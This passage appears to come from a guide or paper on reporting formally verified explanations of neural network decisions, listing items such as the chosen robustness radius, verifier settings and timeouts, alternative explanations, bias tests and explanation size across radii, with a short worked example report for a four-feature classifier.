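3. **Radius.** Give the reason for it, who chose it, and whether they chose it before seeing any explanations. Include the robustness radius for comparison. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) brackets it between a lower bound that a verifier has proved and an upper bound at which a counterexample exists, which is clearer than a single estimate.
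4. **Verifier.** Name the program, whether it is complete, the time limit per query, and how many listed features lack a confirmed adversarial example. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* reports that, on networks with about 230,000 ReLUs and a limit of 60 seconds per query, several hours of computation per image produced no counterexamples. None of the features kept in such a run has been shown to be necessary.
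5. **Other explanations.** State which traversal orders the program tried and list any other explanations it found. If protected features are involved, give the result of the bias test separately.
6. **Size across radii.** Give the size at several radii, including any at which the explanation is empty or trivial. For a group of inputs, give the range as well as the average. La Malfa and colleagues list lengths of 5 ± 5 words at a radius of 0.01 and 7.5 ± 2.5 at 0.1. If these are midpoints and half-ranges, as the numbers suggest, the lengths ran from 0 to 10 words at the smaller radius and from 5 to 10 at the larger one.

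For the four-weight classifier, with feature 1 protected and a known measurement error of at most 1.5, a complete report could be as short as this:

> If features 1 and 2 keep their values, this approval is guaranteed as long as features 3 and 4 each change by at most 1.5 (l∞ distance, original units, any real value). Before computing the explanation, we set the radius to the largest known measurement error. We calculated the result exactly, so there were no timeouts. The only other explanation at this radius is {1, 3, 4}. The smallest explanation is empty up to a radius of 0.5, then has one feature up to 0.833, two up to 1.667, three up to 5 and all four above that. The decision is biased with respect to feature 1 at any radius above 1.25.
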